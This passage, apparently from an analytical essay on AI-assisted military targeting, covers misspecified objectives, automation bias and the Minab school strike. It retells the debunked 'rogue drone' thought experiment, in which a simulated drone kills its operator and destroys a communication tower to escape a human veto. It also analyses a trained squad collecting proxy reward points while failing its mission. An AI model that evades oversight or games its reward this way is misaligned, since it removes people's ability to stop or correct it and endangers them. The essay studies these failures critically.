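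An enemy can also exploit how the objective handles civilian harm. If it works out that the program rejects any strike expected to kill more than 5 civilians, it can park its launchers where a strike would be expected to kill 6. A program with that limit won't assign weapons to the launchers, while a program that ignores civilian harm will, and the strikes will probably kill civilians. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but the attacker must still observe proportionality and take precautions. An objective set when most launchers stood in open country would now produce very different strikes.

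The other party may also be on the same side. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "cobra effect" when an incentive leads people to raise the measure in a way its designer overlooked. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Officers who split one launcher site into three targets do something similar.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether over-optimizing a flawed measure is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on the tail of the distribution of errors. They show that harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are not vanishingly rare.

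A kill probability can't exceed 1, so an estimate for a weapon that truly achieves 0.7 can be at most 0.3 too high, but target values have no upper limit. Suppose one entry in a thousand contains a typing error that turns a value of 10 into 1,000. A list of ten targets contains at least one such error about 1 percent of the time, and a list of a thousand targets 63 percent of the time. If each weapon has a kill probability of 0.5, a program would send seven weapons to the mistyped target before sending the first to a target worth 10. If the mistyped target is an empty shed, the program wastes all seven, and each weapon endangers any families living next to it.

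### When the objective omits something people value

A stronger result concerns objectives that leave something out altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine then maximizes a fixed objective that counts only some of the attributes.

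Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could raise its score by giving up a little more of an omitted attribute.

This may not leave the person worse off, so their second theorem gives conditions under which it must. The main condition is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, the machine eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that without the condition, this guarantee fails.

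A small example, adapted from one about content recommendation, shows the pattern. Let M stand for military gain and S for civilian safety, with M² + S² at most 100, and let the commander value M + S. A program that counts only M starts at M = 6 and S = 8, for a total of 14. It first moves to about 7.1 for each, which raises the total slightly to 14.1. It then continues to M = 10 and S = 0, where the total is 10. Someone who checked after the first few steps would have concluded the program was working well.

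Manne's formula meets some of these assumptions. It omits civilian harm, which can be large enough to outweigh any gain from a strike. The resource constraint fits less well. In the theorem, giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees resources for the objective. In pairing, accepting more civilian harm raises the score only when the more effective weapon is also more dangerous to civilians, as with the large and small weapons earlier. If a third weapon were as effective as the large one but killed ten people instead of four, choosing it would not raise the program's score. There is also no trade-off when the target is in an empty field, because there are no civilians to harm.

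The theorem doesn't predict unlimited losses from a single assignment, because its assumption of unlimited optimization fails there. The stock of weapons is fixed, the score can't exceed the total value of the targets, and the program stops when it has found the best plan. A long campaign comes closer to meeting the assumption, because new weapons and targets keep arriving. Even then, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the guarantee of loss disappears if people can revise the objective often enough or keep the omitted attributes from changing. So the theorem would be most relevant to a force that used the same objective for months while its officers looked only at the score.

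### The rogue drone story

The best-known story of a weapon gaming its objective is fictional. At a London conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles, with a human operator giving the final approval. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton said the drone attacked the operator for refusing some of its strikes and, after the trainers began deducting points for that, destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

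The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, though he still considered it "a plausible outcome". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the event happened, and reported that the thought experiment came from outside the military.

The story is therefore not evidence of how trained weapons behave, but its logic is still worth checking. The drone's reward penalizes killing the operator but not destroying the tower, so it is plausible that the fix would cover one bad action and leave another open. But the drone could learn to destroy the tower only if its training let it attack the tower and see what followed. It would also have to be free to fire when it received no reply. If silence counted as a refusal, it would lose every later target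 by cutting the link. A solver for Manne's formula could not act this way, because it only assigns listed weapons to listed targets, and the tower would not be on the list.

### What trained systems have done

Real training runs give less dramatic results. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a paper from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes training a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village. The task is moving and fighting rather than pairing weapons with targets, but it shows how a reward table works under training. The table, which has no entry for civilians, gave the squad 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy killed. The squad lost 5 points if it was wiped out and 0.5 for each of its own dead. To guide the search, it also earned 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost 0.0008 for each that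 took it further away.

| Version of the training | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Own losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three versions with the highest rewards killed nobody. The only version that killed any enemies scored 2.04, but that score is not comparable with the others because that version used a different reward table.

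Corbett thinks the training probably settled early on a local optimum, a strategy that small changes cannot improve although a very different one would do better. He does not call this gaming. He does not break down the scores, but the reward table suggests where the points may have come from. An episode lasts up to 5,000 steps. If each step is one decision, a squad that kept approaching for the whole episode would earn up to 10 points, while killing ten enemies and destroying their unit earns 9.5. A squad could even gain points by walking back and forth, since a step forward earns more than a step back loses.

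Such a squad scores well and fails at its task, which fits the definition of a specification problem. But a quick victory without losses would have scored higher than any of these runs, so stronger optimization might have found it and served the purpose better. In the bus example, by contrast, the thorough search for fewer miles caused the harm. The result is good evidence that a trained system can collect points for a proxy while ignoring the goal, but weak evidence that stronger training makes this worse.

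Training worked better when the reward was closer to the purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a program to assign four defensive weapons to 50 attacking drones. For each drone that got through, the program lost points in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the value of the zone it hit. After 80 million training steps, the program allowed about 22 percent less damage than a hand-written rule. Nothing suggests that it exploited a loophole in the reward, and it had little opportunity to, because damage to the zones is nearly what the defender wants to prevent.

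That result is limited because the simulated drones follow fixed routes and don't react to the defence. If the trained program tended to neglect the least valuable zone, a real enemy could notice and send its drones there. The reward also ignores where debris and stray shots land. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a trained model does better on its training data than on new data. Palmas tested the program on hundreds of simulated attacks, which guards against overfitting to particular attacks but not to the simulator's assumptions.

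### How much pressure a pairing program exerts

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters for ordinary pairing. Most of the alarming cases involve a long search through a huge space of possible behaviours. A pairing program compares a few suitable weapons for each target and stops at the highest-scoring plan. It cannot invent a new kind of action, and its scores have an upper limit. The real differences between weapons are often large compared with the errors in their scores, so the program usually picks the right one. Analysts, lawyers and commanders then review the result.

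Better solvers also add little, because good heuristics already come close to the optimum. A headquarters that replaces a good heuristic with an exact method barely raises its scores and so, by the definition at the start of this section, barely increases the optimization pressure.

Adding options increases the optimizer's curse, but by less and less. Going from 10 options to 100 raises it by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 0.7. Kim and Jang's results show a similar pattern. With 17 strategies and data on 349 people, they calculate that the true chance of exceeding the budget could be about 10 percentage points above the estimate. By their formula, a hundred times as many strategies would raise that margin only to about 13 points. But their guarantee requires independent samples of the real costs, which are rarely available for forecasts of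 civilian harm.

The sceptic is right that a faster algorithm is not to blame for a harmful plan when a greedy rule would have produced nearly the same one. But this also means that a misspecified objective can do harm with very little optimization. In the earlier example of the large weapon L and the small weapon S, the program had only two options and one target, and it still chose the weapon that would kill eight times as many civilians. A greedy rule, or a person with a calculator, would have made the same choice from the same formula.

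A small gain in score can also come with a large increase in harm. Suppose the small weapon had a kill probability of 0.89 instead of 0.8, so that it scored 8.9 points against 9 for the large one. A rough method that picked each weapon half the time would average 8.95 points and 2.25 expected deaths. An exact solver would always pick the large weapon, which would raise the score by less than 1 percent and expected deaths from 2.25 to 4. How often this happens depends on how many near-ties a real target list contains and on whether the rough method picks evenly between them.

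The argument about short lists is stronger for a single assignment than for a campaign. If every option for 1,000 targets exceeded the harm limit in the way described above, about 310 strikes would pass with one option per target and about 975 with ten. The difference would be smaller in real campaigns, where many targets have acceptable options, but it would grow with the number of options the software tried.

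An armed force could measure this effect in its own records by comparing the kill probabilities and harm estimates of the chosen options with later damage assessments. It would check whether results were worse than forecast by a wider margin when the software had compared more options. The Patriot record shows how poor damage assessments can be, and a force that does not investigate civilian deaths would have nothing to compare its harm estimates with.

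## Human approval and the record of AI-supported strikes

Armed forces respond to concerns about what a pairing program leaves out by saying that the program only makes recommendations. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. If the objective function omits a clinic next to the target, the officer who approves the strike can still consider it.

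### What the approver needs

An approver can make up for what the objective omits only if they have enough time to examine the case and information from sources other than the records the program used. They also need real authority to refuse, and they need to see the options the program rejected.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 objects on a target list are wrongly labelled. A reviewer who sees only the record the program used will usually find the wrong labels plausible, and might catch five of them. A reviewer with last week's satellite image and a map of schools might catch 40. A person has approved every strike in both cases, but the first reviewer has missed 45 errors and the second has missed ten.

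Seeing the rejected options matters because a veto can only block the proposed plan. In the earlier choice between the large weapon L and the small weapon S, an officer who sees only L can approve it or leave the target alone, which may seem worse if the target is important. If the screen also showed S, the officer could see that choosing it would lower the kill probability by ten percentage points and spare 3.5 lives on average.

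An officer may have formal authority to refuse a target but be discouraged from using it. If headquarters counts approved targets, the officer has a reason not to hold one up, much as officers in Vietnam had a reason not to question a body count. Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

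### How much time there is

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven in 2022, needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison of headcounts does not show whether the smaller team made more mistakes, and it concerns artillery and missile fire, which is simpler to plan than air strikes.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. If, for example, 20 people had reviewed them all, each working a 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes of working time per target. With 2,000 people, the figure would have been 24 hours. Central Command has not published the number of reviewers, and its staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so the true figure could be much higher than 14 minutes.

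The pace then slowed. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days. Those figures average about 460 a day for the first 12 days and 340 a day for the whole period. At such volumes, even rare errors become likely. If one target record in 500 were badly wrong, 13,000 targets would include about 26 such records, while a staff handling 130 targets would probably encounter none.

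Accounts of Maven also mention a rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour. The number appears to come from a 2024 CSET study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This was the corps's goal, not a measurement of the software's output. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. This is again only an illustration, and it assumes a rate about 24 times the average for the first day in Iran.

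### Experiments on automation bias

Extra time to review a computer's output does little good if people accept the output without checking it properly. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have studied it for decades, at first mainly in aviation.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but the instruments were always right, and every student could read them. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students using the aid followed the recommendation about 65 percent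 of the time. They often did not look at the instruments.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues report experiments that are closer to targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to chance level, about 50 percent.

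The participants were not trained officers. They had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against, so deferring to it was not obviously foolish. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the approver has no independent information. It is a fair model of an officer who sees a recommendation and little else, but it does not represent a full targeting staff well.

How much people rely on AI seems to depend partly on how much they know about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, those who knew least were slightly averse to it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could be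 worse than no course, but a survey of the general public is weak evidence about soldiers.

### The school in Minab

The strike most relevant to the value of human approval took place on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the Iran war. AP (2026) reconstructed it from video, satellite images and interviews. At about 9:40, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and telephoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after he left. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

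Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, spent months identifying the victims and has named 157 of the dead. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13, and 26 of the 34 adults worked at the school. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. Other reports give higher totals, such as the 175 deaths reported by TRT World, but none is based on a comparable list of names.

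The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it. A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). TRT World, citing The New York Times, reports that investigators believe Central Command officers produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

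In 2019 a US government analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which recounts a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had stood for at least three years, so even the old pictures should have given a careful reader some reason to doubt the label.

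The target's entry came with a warning. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Doctrine also offers an optional vetting step that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

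Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts there had weakened a separate safeguard by stopping the office's work on updating no-strike lists. Bryant has an interest in defending his former office. He also said that everyone there already knew the list was out of date, so the cuts may have kept the problem from being fixed rather than caused it.

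### What officials say about AI's role

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime", a phrase Klare quotes. Former military officials told the news site Semafor much the same, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although his article lists AI as only one of several causes.

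It is also unclear how the building got onto the day's target list. Klare writes that it joined an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, whereas TRT World reports that officers produced the coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both Palantir's statement and the Bloomberg account may be true, because people can rely too much on software that is working as designed.

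The Pentagon has not released its official findings, which could clear up much of this. Analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. According to CNN's sources, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence, by early July. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it and that the two could not run at the same time. The investigating general gave Central Command a report in April. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years.

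In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and President Trump told an interviewer that he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. By comparison, the Defense Department accepted responsibility within a month of the August 2021 US missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

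### Which diagnosis fits

One way to sort these causes is to ask, as with the school bus routes, which change would have spared the school.

A correct label would have prevented the civilian deaths, so bad data is the best-supported part of the diagnosis. A better objective for choosing weapons would not have prevented them, because the program would have used the same incorrect record. Even with a very large penalty for civilian deaths, it would have counted anyone inside as part of the target, and it would have had no basis for ranking a night strike above one on a school morning.

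The constraint suggested earlier, which excludes targets whose records nobody has checked recently, is a partial exception. But according to CNN, the commanders had a warning that records had not been checked recently and disregarded it. A constraint is harder to ignore than a warning, though people in that much of a hurry might have switched the constraint off.

Weak review was therefore the second cause. Of the conditions for useful approval, the commanders had the authority to refuse but lacked the most important independent information, the 2019 note. Still, they had been told that the record was unreliable and did not take the time to verify it. Automation bias explains this poorly, because they overrode a caution in their own database. It may explain a different step if, as the Bloomberg account implies, analysts trusted software to do checks that they once did themselves.

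No public evidence suggests that anyone meant to hit a school. But the staff cuts were deliberate, and the decision to proceed on old intelligence also looks deliberate if CNN's sources are right. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to meet the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it.

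Minab is therefore mainly a case of bad data and weak review, and policy was partly responsible for the weak review. The objective could also have been misspecified at headquarters, if headquarters judged plans by the number of targets ready on the first day. The word "expediency" suggests this, but one word from anonymous sources isn't enough to establish it.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but brought it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This is a plausible account of how such errors multiply, but it is unproven for Minab because the record had been wrong for years and reviewers working at an ordinary pace had missed the error more than once.

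### Early Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI support raises or lowers civilian harm overall. The closest thing to a test is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a before-and-after comparison that Airwars and The Intercept published in November. It covers an earlier version of Maven, which detected objects in drone video but did not match weapons with targets.

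Shabibi describes a 2019 raid near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He says the three were driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but the person who approved the strike misjudged who was in it.

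Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven reached an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
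| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be chance with samples this small.

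Other things besides Maven also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules requiring commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. Because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret in either direction.

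Shabibi acknowledges these other factors. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, and he considers it close to impossible to isolate the effect of AI in a large enough sample. He concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or improved accuracy, and the figures support this. The figures are no better evidence that AI increased harm, although readers could take the headline to mean that it did.

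The software of that period was weak enough to make an increase plausible. The first models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites through The Intercept. Somalia may have been easier, because Maven's developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, as Shabibi also reports in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the study. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Newer models may well be more accurate.

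Official records would have been little help to Shabibi. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Yet The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded.

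### The case that the tools reduce harm

Supporters of these systems argue that software gives staff more time to think, and Cooper says it leads to better decisions as well as faster ones. A Palantir spokesperson, answering questions about the Somalia study, called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that large staffs with rigorous procedures made grave mistakes before these systems existed, such as bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

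The argument about time is sound up to a point, and a hypothetical example shows where it becomes uncertain. Suppose 20 people each work 12 hours a day, giving 240 hours in total. Each target takes six hours of collecting information and two hours of checking, and software cuts the collecting to half an hour.

| Use of the software | Targets per day | Hours of checking per target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 |
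| Same number of targets | 30 | 7.5 |
| Same amount of checking | 96 | 2 |
| As many targets as possible with half an hour of checking | 240 | 0.5 |

The same program can be used to nearly quadruple checking or to cut it to a quarter, and a person approves every strike either way. The commander decides how the staff uses the saved hours. Public statements about the strikes in Iran stressed speed and numbers, and CNN's sources described a rush, which suggests that at least some of the time went into more targets. But nobody outside the command knows how long reviewers spent on each target.

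Minab is also the supporters' best example. An American intelligence tool held the information that would have saved the school, and Amnesty International found in satellite images that a wall had been built between the building and the base. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. Because this means repeating the same check across thousands of records, a computer would probably do it better than a tired analyst.

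Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm researcher who has advised the State and Defense Departments, holds a position between the two camps. He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this error if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks tools designed to prevent harm could help, but militaries rarely ask for them. He considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

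### What would settle the question

For each strike, an armed force could record whether AI was used and for what, how long the reviewer spent, which other sources they opened, and which alternatives were on the screen. It could then compare the forecast of civilian harm with the harm an investigation found. If harm per strike fell as checking time rose, supporters of these systems would have a good case. If AI support mainly raised the number of strikes while harm per strike stayed level, total harm would rise even though no individual decision had become worse.

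The samples would need to be much larger than Somalia's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 14 to 20 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, a researcher would need about 600 strikes in each group. The Iran campaign provided many times that number. The groups would also need similar rules and targets, which a force could arrange by introducing the software in some units before others.

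Approval rates alone would show little about how carefully officers review recommendations, because an officer who approves 99 percent of them may be approving without checking or may be checking a list with very few errors. To distinguish these cases, a targeting staff could run exercises in which it plants records with known errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks, varies the time and information that reviewers get, and counts how many of the errors they catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice.

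Outcome data is harder to obtain because it depends on a military's willingness to investigate its own strikes. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job, and one of CNN's sources linked the missing review of the Minab strike to leaders' wish to avoid a repeat of that episode. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command, which has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

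## Ways to repair the objective

The earlier choice between the large weapon L (kill probability 0.9, four expected deaths) and the small weapon S (kill probability 0.8, 0.5 expected deaths) is a simple test for most proposed repairs. A program that maximizes damage picks L. A useful repair would make it pick S, or at least make someone look at the difference before L is used.

### Enough effect first, then the least harm

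With ordered goals, the staff states how much military effect it needs, and the program picks the least harmful option that provides it. If the staff requires a kill probability of at least 0.8, both weapons qualify and the program picks S. This brings civilian harm into the objective without anyone having to decide how many target points a death is worth. Dillenburger's "lethality first" rule works this way for aimpoints.

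The change would be easy to make in some existing models. Norkin already allows for a minimum chance of success against each target, and he uses logarithms to turn that requirement into a sum. A weapon with kill probability p contributes −ln(1 − p), so S contributes 1.61 and L contributes 2.30. Destroying a target with 95 percent probability requires a total of at least 3.00, so one L is not enough, but two S are, with a total of 3.22.

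Norkin's second goal is to limit the cost of the weapons, which is also a sum. A modeller could replace each weapon's cost with the civilian deaths expected from using it on that target. Except where two strikes endanger the same people, the program would then only have to minimize one sum while keeping others above a minimum. That is a simpler kind of problem than Manne's. Norkin's paper dates from November 2026 and has no harm term, but the mathematics is probably not the obstacle to adding one.

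With ordered goals, whoever sets the requirement also determines the expected harm. If the force can fire only one weapon and the staff raises the requirement from 0.80 to 0.81, the program switches to L and expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 4. An officer who rounds the requirement up to 0.85 as a precaution may never learn that this raised the expected deaths. The software could reduce the problem by showing how much harm the next lower requirement would avoid.

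A strict order also ignores any effect beyond the requirement. The program would choose S over a weapon with 0.51 expected deaths and a kill probability of 0.95, although most commanders would probably prefer the other weapon. It would also choose a weapon that would kill 40 people if no other weapon met the requirement. Ordered goals therefore need a separate limit on harm and the option of leaving the target alone.

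Sometimes the force can't meet all its requirements. Suppose two targets each need a 75 percent chance of destruction. Meeting both requirements takes four weapons with kill probabilities of 0.5, but the force has only three. Someone then has to decide which target gets fewer weapons, and that decision requires the target values that the method seemed to avoid.

### Planning for wrong estimates

Robust models allow for errors in their inputs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A bi-objective dynamic collaborative task assignment under uncertainty using modified MOEA/D*, study a defender who has to assign both sensors and weapons to incoming targets over several stages. They assume that each true kill probability lies within a known percentage of its estimate, and their program uses a lowered figure. A caution setting controls the reduction, from 0, which leaves every estimate unchanged,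 to 1, which lowers each one to the bottom of its range.

Suppose L has seldom been tested, so its kill probability could be 30 percent lower than estimated, while that of S could be only 5 percent lower. At full caution, L counts as 0.63 and S as 0.76, so even a program that only maximizes damage picks S. The program switches from L to S when caution is set to about 0.43. This counters the optimizer's curse because the least certain estimates are reduced the most. Xu and colleagues point out that, in general, more caution lowers expected performance.

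Their model applies caution only to tracking and destroying targets, and in an attack that kind of caution can increase civilian harm. If both kill probabilities could be 10 percent too high, full caution lowers L's to 0.81 and S's to 0.72, so only L still meets a requirement of 0.8. To protect civilians, the program would have to raise its harm estimates as well. A 50 percent margin raises L's expected deaths from four to six, which exceeds a limit of five, and raises S's only to 0.75.

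A chance constraint works with probabilities instead of ranges. In the earlier example, the estimates had a standard deviation of two deaths, so there was a 97.5 percent chance that at least one of ten options that would really kill six people passed a limit of five. Suppose the staff requires that an option whose true figure is above five have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The estimate then has to be about 1.7 or lower, and the chance that any of the ten passes falls to about 15 percent. An estimate of four for L would fail, and one of 0.5 for S would pass.

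Modellers can also limit the risk of rare disasters, which an ordinary casualty threshold misses, by capping conditional value at risk. This measure from finance averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, it is 4 deaths for a strike that is certain to kill four people and 40 for one with a 10 percent chance of killing 40. Xu and colleagues cite a 2003 weapon-assignment model by Krokhmal and others that used such a limit, but it dealt with uncertain interception probabilities, not harm.

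If the estimates are poor, a cautious enough rule will reject every strike. To keep the combined chance of wrongly passing a strike at 5 percent across all ten options, the staff would have to require an estimate slightly below zero deaths, which no strike can have. A commander would soon switch such a rule off. If the errors were half as large, the threshold would be about 2.4 deaths, so better estimates may help more than a stricter rule.

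A percentage margin also does not change a harm estimate of zero. If the record for the school in Minab implied a military building with no civilians inside, adding 50 percent would have left the forecast at zero.

### A menu for a person to choose from

A program can show an officer the Pareto front instead of settling the trade-off itself. Suppose the options are L, S, two S, and holding fire. As shown earlier, two S give a higher kill probability and fewer expected deaths than L, so the program can exclude L even though nobody has assigned a weight to a death or set a limit.

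South African researchers have developed such menus for air defence. *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment* (Lötter, Nieuwoudt and van Vuuren, 2013) derives four goals from a survey of military experts about what should influence the choice of weapon: leave little surviving threat, spend little on ammunition, engage quickly, and keep every weapon able to fire again. None of these goals concerns people on the ground, who may be hit by falling debris.

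The researchers built a model with the first two goals and tested it on a simulated attack by five aircraft on two sites defended by twelve weapons. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the better plans, produced a menu of plans at each of three moments. The last menu had ten options, including these.

| Weapons fired | Cost in rand | Surviving threat value |
|---|---|---|
| One gun | 34,000 | 3.09 |
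| Two guns | 68,000 | 2.90 |
| One missile system, one gun | 1,034,000 | 2.40 |
| Two missile systems, two guns | 2,068,000 | 2.09 |
| Three missile systems, two guns | 3,068,000 | 2.01 |
| Five missile systems, two guns | 5,068,000 | 1.96 |

An officer can see that spending the last two million rand reduces the surviving threat by only 0.05. The officer can also narrow the ten options to three by capping the cost at 3.5 million rand and the surviving value at 2.1.

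However, the menu omits the option of holding fire. Holding fire costs nothing and every other option costs something, so it belongs on any Pareto front that includes cost. The algorithm listed it at the two earlier moments but not at this one. Lötter and colleagues suggest that this may be because one gun was so effective against the most threatening aircraft. That may explain why the search moved away from holding fire, but it does not make the option inferior. The omission hardly matters when attackers are overhead, but in attack planning it would remove the option not to strike.

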